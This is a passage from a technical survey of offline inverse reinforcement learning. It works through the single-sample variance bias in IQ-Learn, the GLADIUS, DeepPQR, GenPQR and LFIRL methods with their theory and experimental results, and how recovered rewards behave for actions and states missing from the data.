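The two-target regression loses half its data offline. Regressing the expert's rewards toward $1/c$ alone would be useless because a constant reward fits perfectly without distinguishing between actions, so the cloning term has to supply the contrast between good and bad ones. An adaptive target could work offline in principle, since penalizing $(r-\lambda_E)^2$ on the expert's steps, alongside the cloning term, would select a reward with the smallest variance. But in a process that never ends, adding a constant to all rewards changes neither the variance nor the behavior,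 so the reward level would again be free to drift. The ordinary squared penalty avoids this because its target is fixed at zero.

Limits on Q, a gradient penalty and LS-IQ's fixed Q target all work without learner data, though the fixed target still flattens the reward. The correction for absorbing states carries over only partly to fixed demonstration data. The analyst can give the expert's recorded endings whatever value seems right, but the correction mattered most for crashes, and good demonstrations may not contain any. If there are none, a penalty averaged over the expert's steps doesn't limit the reward for crashing.

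## Random next states and the bias of single samples

A squared penalty on the implicit reward requires the average $\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]$ over next states. A fixed dataset usually has only one next state for each state-action pair, especially when states are continuous. Offline IQ-Learn therefore squares $Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')$ with the one recorded next state. When next states are random, this creates a bias that more data doesn't remove.

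### Unbiased until squared

Fix a state-action pair and let $X=Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')$, which is random because $s'$ is. Its average is the implicit reward $r(s,a)$, so a single sample is noisy but right on average. The average of a square, however, is the square of the average plus the variance: $\mathbb{E}[X^2]=(\mathbb{E}X)^2+\mathrm{Var}(X)$. Since $Q(s,a)$ doesn't depend on $s'$, all the variance comes from $\gamma V(s')$, and so

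$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[(Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s'))^2\big]=r(s,a)^2+\gamma^2\,\mathrm{Var}_{s'}\big(V(s')\big).$$

Suppose the next state's value is 0 or 2 with equal chance, $\gamma=0.9$ and $Q(s,a)=0.9$. The average next value is 1, so the implicit reward is zero. Each recorded transition gives a reward estimate of either $+0.9$ or $-0.9$. These estimates average to zero, but each has a square of 0.81, so their mean square is 0.81 instead of zero however many transitions are recorded.

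Two independent next states from the same pair would remove the bias, because the product of the two samples of $X$, unlike the square of one, averages to $r(s,a)^2$. This is why researchers call the bias the double-sampling problem. We can draw the second sample from a simulator that can return to an earlier state, but not from a fixed dataset. If a pair occurs ten times in the data, averaging the next values before squaring cuts the bias from 0.81 to 0.081.

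The bias can easily be larger than the quantity it contaminates. At $\gamma=0.99$, values can be about 100 times as large as rewards. If the reward is 1 and the possible next values have a standard deviation of 5, the squared reward is 1 but the variance term is 24.5. (This bias is unrelated to the "reward bias" that Al-Hafez and colleagues find in IQ-Learn, which comes from the value it gives to absorbing states.)

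### How the bias changes the selected reward

The variance depends on $Q$, so it affects which Q-function minimizes the loss, which a constant error of 0.81 would not do. A squared penalty computed from single samples therefore favors Q-functions that give similar values to all the states an action might lead to.

In a version of the two-state example with random transitions, the action right in state 1 reaches state 2 half the time and otherwise ends the episode, and the expert knows this. The table compares the rewards that a very weak penalty selects using exact averages over next states with those it selects using single next states. Both cases are weighted by discounted visits.

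| | 1, Left | 1, Right | 2, Left | 2, Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.099 |
| Smallest, exact averages | −0.109 | 0.077 | −0.747 | 0.352 |
| Smallest, single next states | −0.127 | 0.090 | −0.865 | 0.234 |

All three rewards produce the expert's policy. The exact penalty already shrinks the prize in state 2 to 0.352. Single samples shrink it by another third by lowering the value of state 2 from 0.640 to 0.522, closer to the end-of-episode value of zero. Weakening the penalty doesn't help, because the same factor multiplies the squared reward and the variance. With a stronger penalty, the bias also affects the policy.

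The variance term is just another regularizer in imitation, possibly a useful one, but it is a problem for reward recovery because it makes the selected reward depend partly on how random the environment is.

With deterministic transitions, $V(s')$ has no variance, so the bias disappears. Transitions are deterministic in text generation and nearly so in the MuJoCo tasks. The bias also disappears if an action's possible next states all have the same value.

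### Estimating the average first

One remedy is to fit a model of the transition probabilities and average $V$ over its predictions. Kang describes one such method, offline ML-IRL, by Zeng and coauthors. It fits the model by maximum likelihood, solves for the soft policy in that model, and adjusts the reward to make the expert's recorded actions more probable. A penalty discourages high values in parts of the model that the data don't cover. Kang objects that transition models are hard to estimate in high dimensions, that their errors carry over into the values, and that the method brings back the nested loop. In the example with next values of 0 and 2, a model that gives the better outcome a 60% chance instead of 50% makes the implicit reward wrong by 0.18.

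The inverse Bellman equation depends on the distribution of next states only through the average of $V(s')$. A second function $\zeta(s,a)$ can learn this average by minimizing the mean of $(V(s')-\zeta(s,a))^2$ over the recorded triples. The best prediction under squared error is the conditional mean, so with enough data and a suitable model, $\zeta(s,a)$ approaches $\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]$ and the reward is $Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\zeta(s,a)$. The shifted Q-function in deep inverse Q-learning serves the same purpose for the hard maximum, and methods that begin by fitting the policy use similar regressions in stages.

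If $Q$ is still changing, though, training on the squared loss $(Q-\gamma\zeta)^2$ with $\zeta$ held fixed uses the wrong gradient, even when $\zeta$ is exact. Changing $Q$ also changes the next-state values, and this gradient leaves out that effect.

### Canceling the variance

Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL and Dynamic Discrete Choice Model*, keep the single-sample square and use $\zeta$ to subtract its variance. Their algorithm, GLADIUS, trains $Q$ on two losses. The first is the cloning loss, $-\log\pi_Q(a\mid s)$, where $\pi_Q$ is the softmax of $Q$. The second applies only to steps where the expert took the anchor action $a_s$, whose reward $g(s)$ the analyst knows:

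$$\big(g(s)+\gamma V(s')-Q(s,a_s)\big)^2-\gamma^2\big(V(s')-\zeta(s,a_s)\big)^2.$$

The first square is the squared error in the soft Bellman equation at the anchor, computed from one next state, so on average it is too large by $\gamma^2\,\mathrm{Var}(V(s'))$. If $\zeta$ is exact, the second square averages to this excess. Multiplying out the squares cancels the $V(s')^2$ terms and leaves an expression linear in $V(s')$, so one sample is now enough. In the numerical example, with $g(s)=0$ and $\zeta=1$, both possible transitions give $0.81-0.81=0$. The gradient with respect to $Q$ is also right on average.

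The cloning loss determines the differences between Q-values within each state, and the anchor loss determines their level. The anchor loss contains no unknown reward, so the method doesn't require guessing a reward and solving for its Q-function. The method also needs no penalty to choose among rewards, so it isn't biased toward small ones. But the anchor loss uses only the steps where the expert takes the anchor action. If the expert takes that action 1% of the time, the other 99% of the data don't directly affect the anchor loss.

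Training alternates between the two functions:

1. Draw two small batches of recorded triples.
2. Holding $Q$ fixed, take a gradient step on $\zeta$ to reduce $(V(s')-\zeta(s,a))^2$. This step uses all actions, because the final rewards require $\zeta$ for all of them.
3. Holding $\zeta$ fixed, take a gradient step on $Q$ to reduce the cloning loss plus the corrected anchor loss.
4. Repeat, and at the end compute the reward as $Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\zeta(s,a)$.

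This is a minimization over $Q$ and a maximization over $\zeta$, because improving $\zeta$ makes the subtracted term smaller. Step 2 is unnecessary when transitions are deterministic.

The correction depends on the accuracy of $\zeta$. If $\zeta$ is off by 0.5 in the numerical example, the loss subtracts 0.20 too much, and the estimate of a squared error becomes negative. Overfitting makes the loss subtract too little. A flexible network can memorize the one next value recorded for each state-action pair, so that $V(s')-\zeta(s,a)$ is zero on the training data. The loss then subtracts nothing, and the full bias returns.

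### What the convergence proof assumes

The anchor loss isn't convex in $Q$, so gradient descent could in principle get stuck. Kang and colleagues prove that it doesn't, using the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which for a loss $f$ with minimum $f^*$ requires some $c>0$ such that

$$\tfrac12\|\nabla f\|^2\ge c\,(f-f^*).$$

The gradient can then be zero only at a global minimum. The sum of two functions that satisfy this condition doesn't always satisfy it, but here it does. Kang's explanation is that the cloning loss controls the differences between action-values within each state, while the anchor loss controls their levels.

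The proof assumes a Boltzmann-rational expert, a known anchor reward, a model class that contains the true Q-function, and step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate. It also requires that small changes to the weights can move the outputs of $Q$ and $\zeta$ at all the recorded points independently. Linear models satisfy this if their features at those points are linearly independent. Wide enough neural networks satisfy it with high probability if their weights stay close to their random starting values.

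If we also assume that a near-minimal loss implies a nearly correct $Q$, the root-mean-square error in $Q$ on the expert's visits has two parts. The first falls as $N^{-1/2}$ in the number of transitions, so halving it takes four times the data. The second falls at best as $T^{-1/4}$ in the number of gradient steps, so halving it takes at least sixteen times the steps.

The independence requirement can undermine the correction. If $\zeta$ can take any value at each recorded point and no pair occurs twice, the minimum of its regression loss is the memorized solution that brings the bias back, and the proof shows that training reaches that minimum. The bound on the error in $Q$ also contains constants that must stay bounded as the dataset grows, which seems hard to reconcile with a network that can fit every new point separately. The theory is more convincing when pairs repeat often. With continuous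 states, the correction needs a $\zeta$ too constrained to memorize the data.

### Replacing bus engines

Kang and colleagues tested GLADIUS on simulated data from a standard problem in economics, in which a manager decides each period whether to maintain or replace the engine of each bus in a fleet. Maintaining an engine costs an amount equal to its mileage, which ranges from 1 to 20, and the mileage then rises by 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability. Replacing the engine costs 5 and resets the mileage to 1. The discount factor is 0.95, and each bus supplies 100 periods of data.

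As in the two-state example, the scores of single transitions are misleading here. Maintaining an engine at mileage 1 has a true reward of $-1$. But with the true Q-values that Kang and colleagues tabulate, the score is $-1.69$ if the mileage then rises to 2 and $-0.56$ if it rises to 5.

Two of the methods compared, the classic nested loop and offline ML-IRL, were "oracles" that were given the exact transition probabilities and the correct linear form of the costs. IQ-Learn, behavioral cloning and SAmQ, which groups similar states together, were given neither. GLADIUS used a network with two hidden layers of ten units for $Q$. The table gives the average percentage error in the reward over the expert's steps, for the 20% of buses held out from training.

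| Buses | GLADIUS | Nested loop (oracle) | ML-IRL (oracle) | SAmQ | IQ-Learn | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.44 | 3.62 | 3.62 | 4.92 | 114 | 81 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 1.55 | 113 | 72 |
| 5,000 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.43 | out of memory | 119 | 46 |

It's surprising that GLADIUS, a neural network, beat the oracles, which knew the right formula. Kang and colleagues point to the uneven data. Most steps have mileages of 5 or less, where the oracles' estimates were about 1% off and GLADIUS was usually closer. GLADIUS did worse at rare mileages, and estimated a maintenance cost of 8 as 7.63.

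The anchor is probably another reason. Kang names replacement as the anchor in this problem, so GLADIUS would have been given the replacement cost. This fits the results. With 1,000 buses, its estimates of the cost were within 0.013 of 5 at every mileage, even one with only ten replacements. The oracles, which had to estimate the cost, gave 5.03 and 5.04. Replacements made up 43% of the scored steps.

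IQ-Learn's error is over 100%, worse than reporting a reward of zero everywhere, and it doesn't fall with more data. Kang and colleagues attribute this to IQ-Learn not enforcing the Bellman equation. Kang's later lecture note gives a better explanation. IQ-Learn's implicit reward satisfies the equation by construction, but without an anchor, the penalty alone determines which of the rewards that fit is selected. The size of the gap therefore mostly reflects the information the anchor supplied.

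A harder version added up to 100 irrelevant variables to the state, redrawn at random every period. With 1,000 buses, GLADIUS's error rose from 1.24% with two such variables to 2.51% with five, 6.07% with 20 and 11.35% with 100. SAmQ's error was slightly higher with two and five (1.79% and 2.77%), but it has no results beyond that. Methods that need a table of transition probabilities cannot be used here. Even with 100 extra variables, the $Q$ network has a little over a thousand weights, far too few to adjust its outputs independently at 80,000 training steps. GLADIUS therefore got these good results without meeting the conditions of the convergence proof.

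Neither version is a strong test of the variance correction. If replacement is the anchor, the next mileage after an anchor step is always 1, so when mileage is the only variable, $V(s')$ has no variance in the anchor loss and needs no correction. Adding the irrelevant variables makes the next state random but doesn't change its true value. The experiments do test the regression, which has to average over the outcomes of maintenance to recover the maintenance cost. A direct test of the correction would need an anchor whose random outcomes differ in value, and a comparison with the uncorrected loss.

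Kang and colleagues also compared how well GLADIUS, IQ-Learn and cloning imitate an expert on CartPole, Acrobot and LunarLander. They expected cloning to do best, because any $Q$ that solves the reward problem also minimizes the cloning loss, but a $Q$ that minimizes the cloning loss may not solve the reward problem. On CartPole, all three methods matched the expert from a single demonstration. On LunarLander, GLADIUS scored 107% of the expert's return with one demonstration, cloning 103% and IQ-Learn 84%. With seven demonstrations, cloning scored 106%, IQ-Learn 105% and GLADIUS 101%. Scores varied between episodes by 10 to 22 percentage points, so most of these differences are too small to rank the methods.

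## Fitting the policy first and the reward afterwards

GLADIUS learns the differences between action-values within each state and their overall level at the same time. An analyst can instead learn them in sequence, first estimating $\log\pi$ by behavioral cloning, then solving the linear equation for $V$ that a normalization gives, and computing the reward as $\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]$.

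### DeepPQR

*Deep PQR* (Geng, Nassif and colleagues, 2020) turned this order into an algorithm for neural networks. PQR stands for policy, Q-function and reward. The method needs an anchor action $a_0$ whose reward $g(s)$ the analyst knows in every state.

Any method that imitates the expert can supply the policy. Geng and colleagues use adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) and discard the reward it produces. For the Q-function, they begin with the anchor alone, rewriting the linear equation for $V$ in terms of $Q(s,a_0)=V(s)+\log\pi(a_0\mid s)$:

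$$Q(s,a_0)=g(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a_0)}\big[Q(s',a_0)-\log\pi(a_0\mid s')\big].$$

The algorithm starts with the steps where the expert chose the anchor action. It uses the current network to compute the right-hand side at each recorded next state, fits the network to these values, and repeats. Adding $\log\pi(a\mid s)-\log\pi(a_0\mid s)$ to the anchor's Q-value then gives the Q-values of the other actions. A final regression on all the steps predicts $V(s')$ from $s$ and $a$, and the reward is $Q$ minus $\gamma$ times this prediction. The targets stay frozen while each network trains, so a random next state only adds noise to a regression and doesn't cause the single-sample bias.

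How much do errors in the policy matter? Suppose the estimate of $\log\pi$ is off by at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere. Each step of the linear equation for $V$ adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$, so $V$ is off by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The error in the reward is then at most

$$\varepsilon+\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}=\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

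This is the policy term in the bound that Geng and colleagues prove; the other terms account for the two regressions and the finite number of rounds. They regard the amplification as mild, which is fair at $\gamma=0.9$, where the factor is 20, but less so at $\gamma=0.99$, where it is 200. The amplification reaches these factors only if the errors combine in the worst possible way at every step.

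In a simulation with 50,000 steps and a nonlinear reward, DeepPQR recovered the reward more accurately than maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, AIRL and a linear choice model. To make the comparison fairer, Geng and colleagues first shifted the competitors' rewards to zero at the anchor. But the simulated reward was zero there, as DeepPQR assumes, while AIRL assumed a reward that doesn't depend on actions and the choice model assumed a linear one.

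They also studied how 11 US airlines chose which of 1,770 city-to-city markets to enter, with staying out as the anchor. The five markets with the highest estimated rewards for American Airlines all involved Dallas, its biggest hub, which makes economic sense. When they raised the number of non-stop competitors from five to nine, the model predicted that most airlines would enter less often but that American would enter more often. Geng and colleagues attribute this to unobserved factors that attract American and its competitors to the same markets. A reward fitted to choices can include the effects of such factors even when the anchor is right.

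### One classification and repeated regressions

DeepPQR learns the anchor's values only from steps where the expert chose the anchor. van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, drop this restriction, and allow any normalization that fixes the average reward $g(s)$ under a reference policy $\mu$. Their method, GenPQR, treats $\log\pi-g$ as if it were an observed reward and evaluates the reference policy under it:

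$$Q^\mu(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)-g(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\sum_{a'}\mu(a'\mid s')\,Q^\mu(s',a')\Big].$$

$Q^\mu$ is an ordinary Q-function, with no entropy term, and it belongs to the reference policy, not to the expert. The normalized reward is

$$r(s,a)=g(s)+Q^\mu(s,a)-\sum_b\mu(b\mid s)\,Q^\mu(s,b).$$

This works because subtracting $g$ from the reward we want makes the reference policy's average reward zero in every state, so its value is zero everywhere. Replacing the reward we want with $\log\pi$ removes a shaping term with potential $V$, which lowers every policy's value in state $s$ by $V(s)$. The reference policy's value under $\log\pi-g$ is therefore $-V(s)$, so evaluating that policy and flipping the sign gives the missing soft value.

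In the two-state example, the reference policy always goes Left, with a reward of zero. In state 2, $Q^\mu$ is $-1.386$ for Left and $-0.288$ for Right. In state 1, it is $-1.099$ for both actions, with Right's value calculated as $-0.405-0.5\times1.386$. Subtracting Left's value in each state gives the true rewards, which are 1.099 for Right in state 2 and zero for everything else.

With a fixed dataset, the algorithm is:

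1. Train a classifier to predict the expert's action from the state, and take the log of its probabilities.
2. Start with $Q^\mu=0$.
3. For each recorded triple, compute the target $\log\hat\pi(a\mid s)-g(s)+\gamma\sum_{a'}\mu(a'\mid s')\,Q^\mu(s',a')$.
4. Fit a new $Q^\mu$ by regressing the targets on $s$ and $a$. Go back to step 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Compute the reward from the last $Q^\mu$.

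van der Laan and colleagues recommend a number of rounds proportional to $\log n$ for $n$ triples. The constant matters. To shrink the starting error by a factor of $\sqrt n$ with 10,000 triples, the contraction guarantee requires 44 rounds at $\gamma=0.9$ and, as for the soft Bellman equation, about 460 at $\gamma=0.99$, which is more than a few regressions. The reward may settle much sooner than $Q^\mu$, because repeated averaging over next states tends to make the leftover error the same everywhere, and a constant error cancels in step 5.

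### How errors reach the reward

Let $\|\cdot\|$ be the root-mean-square size of an error over the expert's data. The main bound is

$$\|r-\hat r\|\le\big(1+\sqrt{C_\mu}\big)\Big\{\|Q^\mu_{\hat\pi}-\hat Q\|+\Big(1+\frac{\gamma\sqrt{C}}{1-\gamma}\Big)\|\log\pi-\log\hat\pi\|\Big\}.$$

Here $Q^\mu_{\hat\pi}$ is the exact solution for the estimated policy, so the first term in braces is the error of the regressions and the second is the error of the classifier. $C_\mu$ is the largest ratio of $\mu(a\mid s)$ to $\pi(a\mid s)$, and $C$ is $C_\mu$ times two measures of how well the expert's states match those the reference policy would visit. If the expert takes the anchor action a quarter of the time in every state, $C_\mu=4$ and the leading factor is 3. If the expert takes it 1% of the time, the factor is 11.

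For simple model classes that fit each round's targets, the error falls as $1/\sqrt n$. But the classifier's part of the error is multiplied by $1/p^2$, where $p$ is a lower bound on every action probability, true or estimated. This factor is 10,000 when $p=0.01$. It comes from converting likelihood errors into errors in $\log\pi$ under worst-case assumptions, so it will usually overstate the error by a lot.

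Rewards recovered this way are less accurate for actions the expert rarely takes. Suppose the analyst estimates action probabilities by counting, in a state with 1,000 visits. If the expert takes an action half the time, its estimated log-probability has a standard error of about 0.03. If the expert takes it 1% of the time, the standard error is about 0.31, and that error carries over directly to the action's estimated reward. If the rare action is the anchor, the error also affects the estimated rewards of all the other actions in the state and of the steps that lead there.

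Clipping the probabilities reduces the noise but introduces bias. In their experiments, van der Laan and colleagues clip at 0.01, so no log-probability falls much below $-4.6$. An action that the expert takes once in 10,000 steps has a true log-probability of $-9.2$, so the recovered reward would greatly understate how unattractive the action is.

### GenPQR against DeepPQR

The experiments adapt DeepPQR's simulation, with five-dimensional states, five actions, trajectories of ten steps and a discount factor of 0.9. Both methods used the same AIRL policy, so the differences in their results come from the later stages. Each result is an average over 100 runs.

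| Trajectories | Steps with the anchor | DeepPQR: squared error | GenPQR: squared error | DeepPQR: correlation | GenPQR: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 311 (16%) | 2.60 | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 1,559 (16%) | 1.48 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 2,500 | 6,280 (25%) | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

GenPQR also took about 30% less time. Its advantage is large when anchor steps are scarce but almost disappears when they are plentiful. In a quick pilot with up to 40 actions and the same total amount of data, DeepPQR got sharply worse as the number of anchor steps fell, while GenPQR was less affected.

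van der Laan and colleagues explain the difference by GenPQR's use of the full sample. That needs a qualification. If $Q^\mu$ were a table, its entry for the anchor in a given state would still depend only on the recorded anchor steps, and the two methods would converge to the same reward. The extra data help only because a neural network shares what it learns across actions. The one in these experiments encourages this by splitting $Q^\mu$ into a part for the state and a part for the action.

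Another comparison varied the components, using 1,000 trajectories and a more common anchor. Plain behavioral cloning followed by neural regressions had the lowest squared error, 0.37, compared with 0.63 with the AIRL policy and 0.79 for DeepPQR. When boosted decision trees replaced the neural regressions, GenPQR's error rose to 1.07, close to the 1.17 of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. So the choice of regression method matters a good deal, although the trees got only four rounds and the network got eight. Using $\log\pi$ as the reward gave an error of 3.40.

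These tests favor the method in two ways. The true reward satisfies the anchor assumption. Transitions are also deterministic, except when a trajectory leaves the permitted region and restarts at random, so the experiments hardly test how well the regressions average over random next states.

### Confidence intervals

A recovered reward is usually an input to another calculation, such as how much better one policy would do than another. Machine-learned estimates don't give that calculation a reliable margin of error, because the smoothing that stops a network from overfitting also biases its estimates. Van der Laan and colleagues correct this bias and derive confidence intervals in their work on efficient inference.

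Take the value of some fixed policy $\pi_1$ when $\log\pi$ is the reward. They start from the estimated value and add two corrections, each averaged over the recorded steps. One corrects the classifier:

$$\rho(s)\Big[\frac{\pi_1(a\mid s)}{\hat\pi(a\mid s)}-1\Big],$$

where $\rho(s)$ compares how often $\pi_1$ would visit the state with how often the data do. If $\hat\pi$ is right, this averages to zero. Suppose there is a single decision and the expert goes Right 75% of the time, but the classifier estimates 70%, and $\pi_1$ always goes Right. The estimated log-probability is $-0.357$ instead of $-0.288$. The correction adds $0.75/0.70-1=0.071$, and the error shrinks from 0.069 to 0.002. The other correction does the same for the fitted Q-function, using the amount by which each recorded step violates its Bellman equation.

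The remaining terms are products and squares of errors. The corrected value can therefore have an error of order $1/\sqrt n$ and a valid interval even if the classifier and the Q-function converge fairly slowly. The theory requires fitting the models on different trajectories from those used in the corrections, and it assumes that every action has at least some minimum probability.

In simulations with 10,000 trajectories, the correction cut the bias from 0.082 to 0.014 for a fixed policy, and from 0.064 to 0.009 for an expert who adapts to a counterfactual choice problem. The nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 97% and 94% of the time, respectively. With 2,500 trajectories, they did so 94% and 90% of the time.

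Two applications use existing economic data to estimate the effect of removing one option. The first covers 731 episodes of illness among American workers, who decided each day whether to work and whether to see a doctor. Forbidding visits in the first three days would lower the expected discounted number of visits by 0.225 (interval 0.198 to 0.251, at $\gamma=0.9$). The second uses the contraception data that Hotz and Miller studied. Removing sterilization would change expected discounted births by only $-0.006$ (interval $-0.018$ to 0.006), because most affected couples would switch to temporary contraception.

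In both cases, the estimated value rises when people lose an option, by 0.38 for the workers and 0.35 for the couples. These values include rewards but leave out the entropy bonus or, in the economists' version, the taste shocks that made people pick the forbidden option, so the rise doesn't mean that people would welcome the ban. Likewise, removing Left from state 2 of the two-state example raises the average reward there from 0.82 to 1.10 but lowers the soft value from 1.39 to 1.10.

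The intervals cover sampling error, but not the assumptions. With working and not seeing a doctor as the anchor, the reward for staying home without a visit at the start of an illness is 0.18 at $\gamma=0.9$ (interval $-0.08$ to 0.43) and 0.86 at $\gamma=0.99$ (interval 0.35 to 1.37). The data don't show which discount factor is right, yet whether workers seem to clearly prefer staying home depends on it.

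### Continuous actions

GenPQR has a version for continuous actions, in which a log-density replaces $\log\pi$ and integrals replace the sums. But densities are hard to estimate when an action has many components, such as the movements of all the joints in a robot hand. Chen and colleagues estimate only the slope of the log-density. Since $\log\pi(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$ and $V$ doesn't depend on the action,

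$$\nabla_a\log\pi(a\mid s)=\nabla_a Q(s,a).$$

A diffusion policy supplies the left-hand side. Such a policy generates an action by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. To train it, one adds noise to the expert's actions and has a network predict that noise. When the noise is small, minus the prediction divided by the noise's standard deviation approximates the slope of $\log\pi$. Their method, Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning (LFIRL), then runs through these stages once (with a uniform baseline policy and a temperature of one):

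1. Fit a Q-network whose slope with respect to the action matches the diffusion policy's. An extra loss pushes the Q-value of each expert action above those of nearby actions by a margin.
2. Fit $V$ by minimizing the average of $e^z-z-1$, where $z=Q(s,a)-V(s)$ and $a$ comes from the baseline policy. At the minimum, $e^z$ averages to one, so $V$ is the log of the average of $\exp Q$. This avoids computing an integral over actions.
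3. The slopes leave a free offset $b(s)$ in each state. Fit it by minimizing the square of $Q(s,a)+b(s)-\gamma\,[V(s')+b(s')]$, with a small penalty on $b^2$ and a further loss that pulls Q-values in absorbing states to zero.
4. Add the offset to $Q$, refit $V$, and train a reward network to predict $Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')$.

The data can't determine the offset $b$ in stage 3, which Chen and colleagues call calibration. An absorbing state fixes only its own offset. In other states, stage 3 mostly selects the offset that makes the implicit reward small in mean square, as IQ-Learn's penalty does, and it squares a quantity computed from a single next state. The margin in stage 1 conflicts with the assumption that the expert doesn't always choose the best action in the neighborhood. Performance depends heavily on this margin. In the smallest maze, a policy trained on the recovered reward succeeded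 98% of the time with a margin of 1, but 57% with 0.5 and 61% with 2.

The method is offline, but several stages use trajectories from the baseline policy as well as demonstrations. A robotics lab can record these baseline trajectories far more easily than a hospital can.

Chen and colleagues tested LFIRL on three mazes, Franka Kitchen (a robot arm doing kitchen tasks), Adroit Pen (a robot hand turning a pen) and Push-T (pushing a T-shaped block into position). They compared it with eight methods: AIRL, IQ-Learn, ValueDICE, online and offline ML-IRL, CLARE (another offline method), and DRAIL and DIFO, two adversarial methods that use diffusion models. The table shows the correlation between recovered and true rewards, and the training time, including that of the diffusion policy.

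| Task | LFIRL | Best alternative | IQ-Learn | LFIRL, hours | Fastest alternative, hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 1.38 |
| Medium maze | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 1.07 | 2.65 |
| Large maze | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 1.80 | 3.05 |
| Franka Kitchen | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.34 | 1.87 | 3.33 |
| Push-T | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 1.57 |
| Adroit Pen | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 1.71 | 3.79 |

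LFIRL leads on five of the six tasks, usually by a small margin, but the best alternative varies by task and none is as consistent. Its correlation averages 0.77, against 0.69 for ML-IRL, the next best. Its rank correlation, which compares only the ordering of the rewards, averages 0.85, against 0.76 for DIFO. The speed-up ranges from 1.7 to 3.2 times, or from 2.1 to 4.9 times if a trained diffusion policy is already available. However, LFIRL's last stage produces a reward, so anyone who wants a policy still has to train one.

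A high correlation also doesn't guarantee a useful reward. In the medium and large mazes, where the correlations were 0.76 and 0.84, policies trained on LFIRL's reward reached the goal only 39% and 31% of the time. Removing the offset made results worse on every task, as did using only a half or a quarter of the demonstrations.

### Staged or joint

In a joint method such as IQ-Learn, the reward penalty also changes the policy, so a poor result could come from either one. In a staged method, the normalization can't affect the policy, and the analyst can test the classifier on held-out data before computing any reward. In the GenPQR experiments, the AIRL policy had an average held-out loss of 1.608, almost the same as the $\ln5=1.609$ from guessing uniformly among five actions. Either the expert was close to random or AIRL had learned very little about it, and the better rewards from behavioral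 cloning suggest that AIRL was at least part of the problem.

Held-out loss is a weak check on rare actions. Suppose the expert takes an action 1% of the time and the classifier estimates 0.1%. The average loss rises by only 0.014, which is easy to miss, but the action's log-probability is off by 2.3. Its recovered reward is off by about the same amount if the anchor is a different action. An analyst who cares about rare actions should compare their predicted and observed frequencies directly.

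Joint training doesn't remove this problem, because any Q-function whose softmax fits the data contains the same log-ratios. A penalty on the reward can limit extreme values, but it distorts the policy. In a staged method, however, later stages can't correct errors from earlier ones. When Chen and colleagues added eight times as much noise in the first stage, which makes the slopes less accurate, success in the small maze fell from 98% to 68%.

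An analyst can also combine the two routes, because GenPQR accepts a policy from any source, including IQ-Learn. GenPQR can convert a reward from one normalization to another without refitting the policy, so an analyst unsure about the anchor can try several and see which conclusions hold for all of them.

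## Rewards for states and actions without data

No formula gives the reward for an action the expert never took, or for a step out of a state the expert never reached, although a known formula does give the change in a recovered reward when the anchor is switched. Anyone who optimizes the reward will need both of these missing rewards, because a new policy, such as that of the driver who must keep right, rarely stays within the states and actions the expert demonstrated.

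### What the loss constrains

Offline IQ-Learn adds a squared penalty on $Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')$ to the cloning loss, and both terms use only recorded triples $(s,a,s')$. How much they constrain the reward for an unrecorded step depends on which part of the triple is missing from the data.

If the expert visited a state $s$ but never took action $b$ there, $Q(s,b)$ still enters the loss through $V(s)$. The cloning term pushes it down without limit, because any probability on $b$ takes probability away from the actions the expert did take. In a table with two actions, plain gradient descent on the cloning term widens the gap between their values roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps, so training ten times as long adds about 2.3 to the gap. The data therefore determine which action is preferred, but the size of the preference depends on when training stops. The reward of $b$ also depends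 on the value of the state that $b$ leads to, which the data don't record.

A state can also appear in the data only as a next state. This happens at the end of a truncated recording, and much more often in thinned demonstrations. When Garg and colleagues keep one step in 20, almost every recorded next state has no recorded action. The cloning term doesn't include such a state, and the penalty constrains only $V(s')$, a single number for all the actions together.

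Suppose every recording of the two-state example stops on arrival in state 2. A very weak penalty then selects $V(2)=\ln4$ and a reward of zero for both actions in state 1. These answers are correct only because the true rewards in state 1 happen to be zero. If going Right had earned 1, the method would still have returned zero and would have raised $V(2)$ by 2 to compensate. The recordings also contain no actions taken in state 2, so they provide no evidence about which action is better there.

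If a state never appears in the data, the loss does not include its Q-values. In a table they stay at their initial values, but in a neural network they change whenever the shared weights change, and no data can correct them.

### How an invented value spreads

The soft value $V(s')$ sums over every action, including those without data, so a wrong Q-value in one state changes the reward of the step before it. Add a third action to state 2 of the example, absent from the data, and let the network give it a Q-value of $\ln4$. With the other Q-values unchanged, $V(2)$ rises from $\ln4$ to $\ln(1+3+4)=\ln8$, and the reward of Right in state 1 becomes

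$$\ln2-0.5\ln8\approx-0.35.$$

The true reward is zero, but the expert now seems to dislike the move because of an action at the next step that nobody took. If the third action ends the episode, its implicit reward is $\ln4$, or 1.39, which is more than the real prize of 1.10. A planner that maximizes this reward would choose the third action whenever it reached state 2.

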